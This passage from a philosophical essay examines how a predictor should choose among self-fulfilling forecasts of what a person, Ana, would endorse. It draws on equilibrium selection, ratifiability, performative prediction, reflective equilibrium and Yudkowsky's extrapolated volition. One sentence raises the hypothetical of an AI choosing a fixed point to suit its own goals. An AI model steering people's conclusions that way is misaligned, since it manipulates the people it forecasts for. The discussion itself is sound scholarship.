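| Rounds of correction | Starting from 0.55 | Starting from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

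Two other rules use only the shape of the curve, not the unannounced probability. The first selects the fixed point with the widest basin of attraction. The basin of 0.1 covers 0.6 of the range and the basin of 0.9 covers 0.4, so this rule selects 0.1. The second selects the fixed point where small errors shrink fastest. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so errors shrink faster at 0.1 and this rule selects it too.

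| Selection rule | Forecast for Ana |
|---|---|
| Nearest fixed point | 0.6 |
| Nearest stable fixed point | 0.9 |
| Repeated prediction from 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Widest basin of attraction | 0.1 |
| Fastest recovery from error | 0.1 |

Three of the five rules give 0.1, but that majority means little because anyone can add rules to the list. The disagreement between 0.9 and 0.1 is more instructive. The midpoint between the two stable fixed points is 0.5, but their basins meet at 0.6, so any unannounced probability between 0.5 and 0.6 is closer to 0.9 but leads to 0.1 under repeated correction.

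Repeated prediction is also very sensitive to small errors in the starting estimate near 0.6. Suppose the predictor estimates Ana's unannounced probability by watching 100 people exactly like her decide without a forecast. If the true probability is 0.55, there is roughly a one in seven chance that more than 60 of them will endorse the bequest. The predictor would then start above 0.6 and announce 0.9 instead of 0.1 because of sampling error alone.

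It's not obvious that the predictor should rule out 0.6 for being unstable, either. Instability matters if someone keeps revising the forecast, but Ana hears only one announcement. If the predictor announces 0.59 instead of 0.6, her probability becomes about 0.588, so the forecast misses by roughly a fifth of a percentage point. Announcing 0.11 instead of 0.1 produces a miss of more than half a point. For a single announcement, then, a small slip causes the smallest miss at 0.6, out of the three values. The case for requiring stability has to rest on later forecasts, such as Ana consulting the predictor again next year or her children asking for their own forecast of what she will do.

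### Rules that come with the method of prediction

A predictor may follow a selection rule that nobody chose. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell imagines a machine that forecasts the world, including the effects of its own forecasts. The machine simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on, each with less computing power than the one above it. The last copy has too little computing power to continue and crashes. The copy above it then forecasts a world in which the machine has given no answer. The next copy up forecasts a world that has received that forecast, and so on to the top, with each layer one step closer to a fixed point.

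For Ana, a crash amounts to silence, so the lowest working copy would predict 0.55 and the copies above it 0.54, 0.52 and 0.51. This gives a reason to start repeated prediction from the unannounced conclusion, but it also makes the answer depend on the number of layers. With six corrections, the machine would announce 0.42, which is neither what Ana would do if told nothing nor what she would do after hearing it.

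The AI safety researchers Treutlein and Hudson study a predictor that adjusts its forecasts to match its beliefs but not to steer events. They describe it as a game between two parts of the predictor. One part sets the forecast p to match the predictor's belief q, and the other sets q to f(p), the probability that would follow the forecast. The equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points of f, where the forecast equals the probability that would follow it. Repeated prediction that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1.

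They also show that smaller corrections work in more cases. If the predictor moves only part of the way towards each response, the slope only has to be below 1. For the contrarian whose probability is always 1 − p, full corrections never settle, but moving a quarter of the way each time takes the forecast from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.475, and it settles at 0.5. Small steps don't change the result for Ana, because every forecast between 0.1 and 0.6 still moves down.

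Another method is to bracket the answer. A programmer who wants an answer quickly, and knows that a fixed point lies between 0 and 1, would try the midpoint, 0.5, find that the response is 0.476, and search the lower half, where the only fixed point is 0.1. The choice of search method would then determine which fixed point is found. Treutlein and Hudson accept that the result will depend on the starting point and the details of the search, and consider this safer than letting an AI choose a fixed point to suit its own goals. They are probably right about safety, but a fixed point reached by an accident of programming is no better evidence of what Ana would endorse than one an AI chose to suit its own goals.

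### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Economists have worked extensively on how to justify choosing one equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory in 1988, and *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains its two main criteria. In a stag hunt, two hunters must each decide, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting a hare is worth x, between 0 and 1, whatever the other hunter does. Hunting the stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both do it, and nothing to a hunter who does it alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

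Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is hunting the stag. Risk dominance compares what a player would lose by abandoning each equilibrium alone. A hunter who deserts the stag hunt loses 1 − x, and one who leaves the hares for the stag loses x. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses, so hunting hares is risk dominant if x is more than a half. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, although they knew the justification was questionable. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the doubt with a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both players do better if both accept, but many people would hesitate.

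Ana's curve doesn't include payoffs, so someone would have to supply them before payoff dominance could select a forecast. It would select 0.9 if a generous will would be better for her, and 0.1 if her children's security matters more. But Ana is spending several months trying to decide which of these is the case. A predictor who already knew which outcome was better for her could recommend it without mentioning fixed points.

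Risk dominance needs less information, because in the two-person stag hunt it means choosing the wider basin. If x is 0.3, hunting the stag is better whenever the other hunter is more than 30 per cent likely to join in, which covers 70 per cent of possible beliefs. For Ana, the corresponding rule gives 0.1.

Measuring basins this way assumes that every starting belief is equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten simply adopt that assumption, and van Damme and Carlsson find the resulting rule somewhat ad hoc. The assumption matters in Ana's case, because a sister who knows that Ana is torn would never begin with a forecast as low as 0.1 or 0.2. If only starting forecasts from 0.3 upwards are realistic, those that lead to 0.1 span a length of 0.3 and those that lead to 0.9 span a length of 0.4, so 0.9 now has the widest basin.

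Experiments give mixed support to these criteria as accounts of what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People chose the stag more often when it was risk dominant, and more often still as its basin grew, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports another experiment, in which only half of the subjects chose the option that both criteria favoured. The width of a basin therefore helps predict behaviour, but not well enough to infer one person's conclusion.

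### Choices that a person would ratify

Philosophers have met the same problem in decisions that involve only one person. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) describes a ratifiable act as "optimal if chosen". The person imagines having finally decided on an option, considers what that decision would reveal, and checks that the option still looks best. Hearing a forecast she trusts would give Ana much the same information as having decided, so a self-consistent verdict is close to a ratifiable one.

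More than one option can pass the check. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who predicts someone's choice and arranges a reward, worth 1 for the first option and 2 for the second, that they receive only if the prediction is right. Ana's sister could do something similar by quietly preparing for the will she expects Ana to make. Suppose that leaving the money to the family is worth 1 to Ana and giving it to the charity is worth 2, but that either choice is worth nothing if her sister hasn't prepared for it. Whichever option Ana settles on, she will infer that her sister foresaw it and be glad she didn't choose the other.

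William Harper's solution was to choose among ratifiable options by their expected value just before the decision. If Ana thinks there is a 0.55 probability that her sister has expected the charity, the charity is worth 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 to her and the family 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so she chooses the charity. Repeated prediction on her original curve started from the same 0.55 and ended near the opposite verdict.

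Relying on present expectations can also lead Ana to the worse option. With Skyrms's probabilities, she would be 90 per cent sure that her sister expected her to choose the family. The family would then be worth 0.9 and the charity 0.2, so Harper's rule selects the family and she receives 1 when she could have had 2. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that these probabilities are out of date once she has decided, because she learns from her decision what her sister predicted.

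*Back to ratificationism?* by Schwarz considers a rule that avoids this result. Ana should compare how well each ratifiable option would turn out, assuming she chooses it, which favours the charity by 2 to 1. Schwarz contrasts this with a model by Skyrms in which a person moves gradually towards whichever option currently looks better, updating their beliefs along the way. In that model, the starting beliefs determine the outcome. Schwarz points out that someone who leaps straight to the best equilibrium will generally do better, but the leap isn't a response to evidence. That is awkward for a predictor, who is supposed to report the conclusion Ana's thinking would reach, even if a different one would be more rewarding.

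Some philosophers doubt that ratifiability matters at all. Schwarz gives a version of Skyrms's objection. Someone may open a black box, open a white box, or leave both shut and receive one cent. A reliable predictor has already prepared the boxes. If she foresaw black, she put $2 in the black box and $1 million in the white. If she foresaw white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black. If she foresaw neither, she left both empty. Anyone who opens a box will wish they had opened the other, so the only ratifiable option is to take the cent, even though opening either box brings at least a dollar.

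The same could happen to Ana. Perhaps she would argue with any forecast about the charity or the family, but would shrug and agree if her sister predicted that she'd put the will back in a drawer and never finish it. That forecast would be the only self-consistent one, but a poor account of what she cares about. Rabinowicz (1988), who had earlier given stability some weight, came to think that it provides no reason for or against an option. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, is more sympathetic to stable decision theories, but shows that no plausible one satisfies Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which most people would find hard to give up. Roughly, the principle says that if you would prefer an option whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it when you don't know whether the event will happen.

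### Committing to no more than is forced

In a theory of truth published in 1975, the logician Saul Kripke found a way to single out one fixed point without favouring any of the others. The theory deals with sentences that refer to their own truth. Calling "This sentence is false" either true or false leads to a contradiction, while "This sentence is true" can be called either without contradiction.

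Kripke begins with no sentence labelled true or false. "Snow is white" gets the label "true" because snow is white, then "'Snow is white' is true" gets the same label, and so on through longer chains. The process stops when no more sentences can be labelled. Logicians call this stage the least fixed point, and every other consistent labelling contains all of its labels. The two troublesome sentences never get a label.

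A predictor could treat Ana's verdicts in the same way, and count one as settled only if she would reach it after either forecast. If she chooses the charity whatever she hears, her verdict is settled. It is unsettled if she follows the forecast, which makes her verdict like "This sentence is true", or if she defies it, which makes her verdict like "This sentence is false".

With probabilities, the predictor starts with every number from 0 to 1 and removes those that no remaining announcement could produce. Ana's responses run from 0.081 to 0.946, so the predictor removes everything outside those limits. The remaining announcements produce responses from 0.093 to 0.926, and the next round leaves 0.097 to 0.915. The limits approach 0.1 and 0.9, where the removal stops. Game theorists eliminate unreasonable strategies in a similar way, and van Damme uses a theorem by Alfred Tarski to show that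 a largest set of surviving strategies always exists.

This rule is the most modest and perhaps the easiest to defend, but it doesn't give Ana's sister a single conclusion to announce. It implies only that Ana's probability of endorsing the charity will end up between 0.1 and 0.9, which her sister could have guessed. Taking "least" to mean the smallest number would give 0.1, but only because the example uses the probability that Ana endorses the charity. If it used the probability that she favours her family, the smallest fixed point would still be 0.1, but that would mean a 0.9 probability of endorsing the charity.

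### Stable mixtures and the difficulty of finding stable points

Several 2026 papers on performative prediction bear on whether a predictor could carry out any of these rules. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) starts from a case with no fixed point. In a version with Ana, she gives if she hears a forecast of 0.5 or less and refuses if she hears a higher one. If each new forecast copies the latest result, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If each forecast is instead the average of all the results so far, the forecasts approach 0.5, and about half of a long series of people who respond as Ana does will give.

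No single forecast in that series is self-consistent, but the series as a whole is stable in one sense. Suppose the predictor draws a forecast from it at random for each new Ana. No fixed forecast would have had a smaller average error on the results that this mixture of forecasts produces, so the predictor has no reason to switch to one. Farina and Perdomo prove that such mixtures exist however people respond to predictions. Any learning method will find one if its long-run average error is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

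Mixtures help when there is no fixed point, but they make things worse for the original Ana by turning her three fixed points into infinitely many candidates. Telling half of a group of Anas 0.1 and the other half 0.9 is also a stable mixture, because each half hears an accurate forecast. Any other split between 0.1 and 0.9 is stable for the same reason.

Finding even one stable point can be hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use a number ρ to measure how strongly a prediction influences the outcome. For a single probability scored by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response function, which is about 1.245 for Ana. When ρ is below 1, simple retraining converges quickly to the only stable point. When ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point to a precision comparable to that small excess is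 as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, which computer scientists don't expect to have a fast method.

This hardness arises when a predictor announces many connected views at once. For a forecast about one bequest, halving the range a few times finds a fixed point. But an AI model that forecasts what Ana will think about the charity, her house, her funeral and which child should be executor has to account for how announcing each view could change the others. To apply the nearest-point or widest-basin rule, it would also need information about fixed points other than the one it found. In practice, it would probably announce whichever stable point its search reached first.

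A predictor can avoid the search by settling for a mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that finding a mixture requires trying relatively few models, roughly the number of adjustable parameters times the logarithm of the required precision. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model. If ρ is above 1, the average may not be stable. For example, the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, but announcing 0.5 to Ana makes her probability 0.476.

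### Which rule would Ana endorse?

The rules give different answers for Ana because each puts a different value first. Choosing the nearest fixed point gives priority to disturbing her as little as possible, and requiring stability gives priority to a conclusion that lasts. Choosing the widest basin gives priority to agreement among predictors that start from different guesses. Payoff dominance selects the conclusion that turns out best. These are all reasonable aims, and the curve provides no basis for ranking them.

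Repeated prediction magnifies whatever determined the starting point, even though it can look more neutral because it only follows Ana's own responses. Dong and Ratliff's *Which Echo Chamber?* (2021) models a company whose workforce affects who applies for its jobs. If a group makes up less than 30 per cent of those hired, fewer of its members apply next time. If it makes up more, its share of applications rises towards half. In the simulations, the hiring rule eventually ignored group membership whichever group it had favoured at first, but when it began by disfavouring the group, the group's applications had dwindled by then.

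Ana's starting point can be just as accidental. The order in which she hears the arguments comes from a solicitor's checklist, and it could put her starting point at 0.7 or 0.4. Repeated prediction then moves 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.1, so a difference of 30 points grows to 80.

Choosing the rule that Ana herself would endorse on reflection raises the original problem again, because predicting which rule she would endorse can change her answer. If her sister says, "You'd want the lasting conclusion closest to where you're leaning now," Ana may find this sensible and adopt it, which leads to 0.9. If her sister says, "You'd want the conclusion that most predictors would reach wherever they started," Ana may find that sensible too, which leads to 0.1. Either prediction would then come true, so choosing between them would take another rule.

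Her sister can stop the regress by asking which rule Ana would choose if nobody predicted her choice. This is probably the best version of the view, since it lets Ana's undisturbed judgment decide how to handle announcements while still giving her a forecast that still holds once she hears it. But it makes the view depend on what Ana would conclude if told nothing, which now decides the rule and, in the nearest-point and repeated-prediction rules, also supplies the starting number. Anyone who rejected that standard because it describes the wrong world is now relying on it at the most important step.

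### When the rules agree

Defenders can reply that Ana's curve is contrived and that the rules will usually agree about real people. The simplest case is when announcements have little influence. There is then only one fixed point, and every rule that picks a single forecast must choose it.

Real responses can break this condition even when nobody is especially suggestible. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Similarly, if the charity sends a fundraiser to visit anyone whose forecast is above 0.7, Ana's response will jump at 0.7 even if the number itself doesn't affect her.

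The rules can also agree when there are several fixed points, but only under stricter conditions. On Ana's curve, all five give 0.1 only if her unannounced probability is below 0.35. The nearest fixed point is 0.6 if that probability is between 0.35 and 0.75, and 0.9 if it is higher. The widest-basin and fastest-recovery rules still give 0.1 when Ana would be 95 per cent likely to endorse the bequest if told nothing, which is a good reason not to use either alone.

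Agreement in simple cases also doesn't guarantee agreement in complicated ones. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories of equilibrium selection, which agree about the two-person stag hunt but generally differ when there are more hunters. Suppose ten hunters catch the stag only if all of them take part, and a hare is worth 0.3. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects hares, because each hunter has to rely on nine others. A rule by Werner Güth, which ignores the number of players, still selects the stag. Similarly, theories that agree about a forecast on one yes-or-no question may disagree about a forecast of someone's considered views on many related questions.

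A single fixed point may still be far from the probability the person would reach if told nothing. Suppose announcing that probability changes it by δ, and the slope of the person's response always stays between −c and c, where c is below 1. The fixed point can then be up to δ / (1 − c) away from the unannounced probability. For the less impressionable Ana, whose slope is 0.2, announcing 0.55 lowers her probability by 0.04, so the gap can be at most 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05, which is its actual size. If her response were f(p) = 0.015 + 0.9p, announcing 0.55 would still lower her probability by only 0.04, but her one fixed point would be 0.15. Every rule that selects one forecast would then give 0.15, so Ana would probably not endorse the bequest, although she would have been slightly more likely than not to endorse it if her sister had said nothing.

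## The case for the whole set of self-consistent conclusions

If Ana's sister settles on one of these rules and announces 0.9, the forecast will come true. But Ana will probably think that her own reflection leads to the charity, although a forecast of 0.1 would have come true just as reliably. Similarly, a doctor who knows that surgery and physiotherapy work equally well for a knee injury misleads the patient by mentioning only surgery, even if everything the doctor says about it is correct.

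The third answer is that the sister should report every forecast that passes the test. Three forecasts pass, so she would report the set {0.1, 0.6, 0.9}. Using a rule to pick one of them may be a sensible way to decide what to tell Ana, but the extra precision comes from the rule, so Ana learns nothing more about herself from it.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, makes a similar argument that involves no announcement. Smith and Railton both appeal to a person's ideal self, and Horne doubts that each person has only one. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, friends and interesting work but cares most about the environment. With full information she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or a green-technology banker, and each of these selves would be consistent. Horne considers giving priority to the self that keeps most of Greenie's present values, much as the nearest-point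 rule does for forecasts. Horne rejects this because closeness can be measured in several ways, such as counting values or weighing their strength, and because a self that resembles Greenie more on the surface is not more truly Greenie.

### Careful reflection can end in more than one place

Epistemologists have argued about this possibility since the 1970s in debates over reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman proposed for logic and John Rawls brought into ethics. A person starts with some judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever seem less secure until the two agree. Early critics objected that this method could lead to incompatible conclusions and so could not justify any of them.

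In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) answer that nobody should have expected a unique result. Two people may reach different conclusions because they began with different judgments or goals. But even one person with a fixed starting point could reach different conclusions by tackling conflicts in a different order, or because several positions are equally good. Goodman and Rawls both allowed for this. Beisbart and Brun compare it to physicists' rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. Each solution does better by some standards and worse by others, and it would be odd to adopt a new theory of justification just to choose between them.

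Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe how Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start out alike, can diverge when they meet a case in which their principle conflicts with their intuition. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, while Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have applied the method of reflective equilibrium correctly, and they may never agree again. In the paper's computer simulations of agents reflecting separately, the agents tended to drift apart, and could do so even with the same starting principles, shared intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts. The agents could not influence one another, so announcements did not cause the drift.

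This makes Ana's several endpoints look less like a peculiarity of her curve. But it doesn't show that real people have many endpoints, because the simulations depend on how their designers chose to model reflection. Beisbart and Brun also mention an opposing argument by Tersman that, as people's beliefs become more coherent, it becomes very unlikely that one person could be justified in believing something and another in denying it. If that is right and also applies to a single person's possible endpoints, longer reflection should shrink Ana's set.

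### What "she would endorse it" means for a set

Supervaluation is a method philosophers use for statements that allow several equally good readings. For example, people could reasonably draw the boundary of "red" on either side of a paint swatch that is between red and orange. Each way of drawing the boundary is called a sharpening of the word. "The swatch is red" is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate if it holds on some but not all.

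Each of Ana's self-consistent conclusions can be treated as one way to make "what Ana would endorse" precise. "Ana would endorse X" is then true if X holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and otherwise indeterminate. For the version of Ana who follows any forecast, "she would choose the charity" is indeterminate. On her original curve, it is true that her chance of endorsing the bequest is at least 0.1 and at most 0.9, and false that it is exactly 0.5. It is indeterminate whether she is more likely than not to endorse it.

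For the Ana who follows forecasts, "either she would choose the charity or she would choose the family" is true because it holds in both conclusions, yet neither half is true on its own. This sounds strange, but Todd, Rabern and Schwarz discuss the same pattern in *Illusions of Commutativity*, using a coin that nobody flips. Many people accept that, if flipped, it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails. Part of the evidence is linguistic, since denying that the coin would have landed heads seems to amount to saying that it would have landed some other way. Supervaluation keeps the either-or claim true without requiring a hidden fact about which side would have come up.

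The philosopher Robert Stalnaker similarly treated a puzzle about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Each answer seems as good as the other, and Stalnaker attributed this to vagueness in the language. Shaffer (2016) argues in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* that a simpler explanation, based only on what people know, is enough. That explanation is harder to apply to Ana, because her sister may know the whole curve and still have three forecasts that would come true.

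On a stricter theory, it is false that Ana would choose the charity and also false that she would choose the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this theory, "premise semantics", which adds background assumptions to the "if" part of a statement and checks whether the "then" part follows. Where there are several sets of assumptions, the "then" part has to follow from all of them. The logic is reasonable, but her sister should avoid saying "it's false that you'd choose the charity", because that sounds like a prediction that Ana will choose the family.

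### Acting on what the conclusions share

A set of self-consistent conclusions can guide action even if it contains more than one. Ana's sister can do what every conclusion in the set supports, rule out what conflicts with all of them, and leave the rest open.

Suppose Ana has £500,000 to leave and three possible recipients. She asks her sister to draft a will while Ana keeps thinking. If her sister announced either of two particular ways of dividing the money, Ana would end up endorsing it.

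| Recipient | First conclusion | Second conclusion | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | £300,000 | £100,000 | At least £100,000 |
| Family | £150,000 | £350,000 | At least £150,000 |
| Old university | £50,000 | £50,000 | Exactly £50,000 |

The sister can write in the common amounts, which total £300,000, and rule out a larger gift to the university. That leaves £200,000 for Ana to divide between the charity and her family later. This is much more useful than saying that Ana's wishes are unclear.

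To find the amounts the conclusions have in common, the sister has to consider what makes the gift worthwhile under each conclusion, as well as its size. If the charity wants £300,000 to build a clinic and could do nothing with £100,000, a gift of £100,000 isn't really acceptable under the first conclusion.

If Ana's sister split the remaining £200,000 equally, the charity would get £200,000 and the family £250,000, a division that appears in neither conclusion. Williams makes the equivalent point about belief in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*. Suppose a bag holds a patch of colour that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline. Someone who counts borderline patches as red should be certain that the patch is red, and someone who doesn't should be 50 per cent sure. Both will agree that 75 per cent is wrong. An equal split might still be second best under each conclusion, but then the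 case for it is that it is a fair bargain, and Ana's sister shouldn't present it as what Ana would endorse.

Horne also considers letting several ideal selves vote on what to do. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If the two ideal selves vote on who should receive the extra £200,000, the charity and the family get three points each and the university gets none, which is the same tie the table showed. Letting each self say how strongly it feels might break the tie, but Horne ultimately prefers to let the actual person choose which ideal self to listen to.

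Anyone who treats every disputed choice as optional can also pass up a guaranteed profit. *subjective probabilities should be sharp* summarises an argument of this kind by the philosopher Adam Elga. In a version with Ana, her sister is offered two bets. Bet A costs the sister $10 if Ana endorses the bequest and pays her $15 if Ana doesn't. Bet B pays her $15 if Ana endorses it and costs her $10 if Ana doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. At a probability of 0.1 that Ana endorses the bequest, A is a good bet and B is a bad one, and at 0.9 the reverse is true. If an act is permissible whenever some member of the set permits it, the sister may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up the guaranteed $5.

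*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* avoids this by applying supervaluation to acts. If an act is permissible under some members of the set but not others, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. This is true of refusing A and of refusing B, but refusing both is definitely wrong because taking both is better under every member. For the will, this means judging whole plans instead of single clauses. The sister would then have to keep track of her earlier choices, because once she has refused A, it is an open question whether she should take B.

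### Yudkowsky on several endpoints

Yudkowsky accepted several self-consistent endpoints in the 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, though of a different kind. The programmers of a superintelligent AI would have to start with a definition of what people would want on reflection. The AI would use it to work out a better definition, then use that one to work out another. Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. The AI could check whether one clearly stood out as best. If there were several, each best by its own standard, Yudkowsky's reply was "okay. Whatever. As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live."

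The passage applies to Ana only by analogy, because its endpoints define what people want, while hers are forecasts that come true when she hears them. Yudkowsky also requires more of an endpoint than self-consistency. The paper calls the acceptable ones "satisficing", meaning good enough, and nothing in it suggests being unconcerned about endpoints that are self-consistent but awful.

Yudkowsky is more cautious in the paper about how the AI should act in the meantime. Where humanity's future course is not yet predictable, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives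 with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the paper he partly retracts this asymmetry because it could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He would include it in the starting design only if it did not have that effect.

In a later, undated remark, Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI that extrapolates a single human. He says the AI should act only on the parts that cohere, and where there are several attractors it should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". This approach is close to how Ana's sister drafted the will. It is also stricter than the 2004 passage, under which any one of the good endpoints would have been acceptable, however the AI reached it.

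Keeping options open can favour one side, and it may not always be possible. If Ana dies before signing a will, her relatives will usually inherit everything, so waiting favours the family. When doctors must treat an unconscious patient tonight or not at all, there may be no way to keep both options open. The closest substitute is the choice that is easiest to reverse, and people will disagree about how much weight reversibility deserves.

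### Self-consistent conclusions can be terrible

Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, uses the example of a perverse donor to illustrate the most serious difficulty. The donor has written you a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million, but first asks you to predict the amount. Whatever you predict, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The results would be the same whatever the sum on the original cheque, and even if the donor changed your figure by only a penny.

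The donor has exactly one self-consistent conclusion, so on the set view "the donor would give nothing" is plainly true, even though the donor had already written a cheque for £1 million. This is a worse problem for the set view than having one bad conclusion among several.

Armstrong admits that donors seldom behave like this, and expects announced and unannounced outcomes to stay fairly close in most practical cases, except when a forecast gives people a new idea. Suppose a company normally makes $100,000 a year. If a clever AI forecasts zero profit, the owner may assume that it has foreseen a disaster, and close the business. A forecast of $10 million might lead the same owner to stake everything on the one risky project that could earn so much. Similarly, if Ana's sister predicted that Ana would leave everything to a monastery, Ana might visit it to find out why, and stay for a month.

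Accurate forecasts can do harm in medicine too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that guide treatment. Such a model can leave some patients worse off and still look accurate, because the patients who do badly are the ones it predicted would. Perdomo describes another failure, in which predictions match the outcomes exactly but explain none of the differences between people. If everyone who hears "50 per cent" decides by tossing a coin, a forecaster who tells everyone "50 per cent" will be right without knowing anything about what anyone values.

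A defender can reply that a report of what someone would endorse is not a recommendation. Some people endorse terrible things after a lot of thought. Horne's Greenie could become a violent eco-terrorist who is informed, consistent and surrounded by friends who share the cause. Leaving that self out of the set would mean judging it by a standard other than what Greenie would endorse.

Acting only where all the conclusions in the set agree also limits the damage, since the marine biologist would veto the bombings. But a bad conclusion can also block good actions. If a third self-consistent conclusion left Ana's whole estate to a con man, the common amounts for the charity, the family and the university would all drop to zero, and nobody, including the con man, would get anything until Ana decided. Yudkowsky's requirement that an endpoint be good enough would exclude that conclusion, but somebody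 would have to decide what counts as good enough, because that standard can't come from the set.

None of this helps with the donor, whose set has only one member. The best repair is probably to add the unannounced conclusion to the set. "What she would endorse if she reflected" doesn't specify whether anyone tells her a forecast, so assuming that nobody does is also a legitimate sharpening. The donor's set then contains zero and £1 million, and it becomes indeterminate whether the donor would give anything. Ana's set becomes {0.1, 0.55, 0.6, 0.9}. The drawback is that self-consistency no longer decides what belongs in the set, and a defender who thought that answers assuming silence describe the wrong world has now accepted one of those answers.

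### Empty sets, wide sets and the case of 0.6

If Ana is defiant, she has no self-consistent verdict, so the set is empty. Any claim then holds in every member of the set, because no member can be a counterexample, and it also holds in no member. The definition would therefore make "Ana would choose the charity" both true and false. It needs an extra clause saying that it applies only if the set has at least one member. If the set is empty, the sister can correctly report that no verdict would survive being announced.

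At the other extreme, a person adopts any forecast exactly, so that f(p) = p. Every number from 0 to 1 is then self-consistent, and the set excludes nothing. A defender can say that this accurately describes such a suggestible person and that any narrower answer would be invented. But the full set gives a trustee no guidance, while the unannounced conclusion would at least give them a number.

A more technical dispute in the original Ana case is whether the unstable forecast of 0.6 belongs in her set. The claim that she would come down firmly on one side, with a chance of either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, is true if the set is {0.1, 0.9} but indeterminate if the set also includes 0.6. Excluding 0.6 means requiring stability as well as self-consistency, which is the kind of selection rule the set was supposed to make unnecessary. It seems better to keep 0.6 and tell whoever uses the report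 that it is unstable.

Allowing for small errors makes it even harder to exclude conclusions. If a forecast counts as self-consistent when it is off by at most 2.5 percentage points, Ana's set becomes two ranges, about 0.06 to 0.15 and about 0.5 to 0.95. The second range contains both 0.6 and 0.9, so there is no gap between them that a predictor could use to separate them.

### Telling Ana the set

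So far, Ana's sister has kept the set to herself. If she tells Ana that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true, that is also an announcement, but the curve f doesn't cover it because f takes only single numbers. The sister needs a more general rule, F, that takes any set she might report and gives the probability that Ana endorses the bequest after hearing it.

Her report is still true as a hypothetical, like the reworded forecast of 0.55, because each of the three forecasts would have come true if she had announced it alone. But it may be false as a forecast that Ana's probability will now be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Ana might decide that forecasts are worthless if three such different ones could all have been right, and go back to thinking as though nobody had spoken. Ana's probability would then be 0.55, which is not in the set.

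Adding 0.55 to the report may not fix it, because Ana could respond differently to four numbers than to three. The report "somewhere between 0 and 1" is always true but useless, and more than one of the narrower reports could come true. For example, Ana might drift to 0.1 on hearing "0.1 or 0.6" and to 0.9 on hearing "0.6 or 0.9". Her sister turned to sets to avoid choosing between numbers, but she would then have to choose between sets. Defenders do better to keep to the hypothetical reading, which gives exactly one set for any response function.

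Even that set can go out of date as soon as Ana hears it. Beisbart and Brun mention a suggestion by Catherine Elgin and others that you have a reason to re-examine your own equilibrium when you learn that someone else has reached a different one. Ana would learn that she herself could have settled at either end, and she might then trust forecasts less. If she came to respond like the less impressionable Ana, her only self-consistent forecast would be 0.5, which her sister's report had excluded.

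## The case that nothing is settled until the person decides

Ana has heard that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if she believed it, and she still has to write a will. The first three answers assume that her conclusion, or the set of her possible conclusions, already exists and that a good enough predictor could report it. According to the fourth answer, Ana makes her conclusion in such a case instead of discovering it, so there is no conclusion for a predictor to report correctly until she decides.

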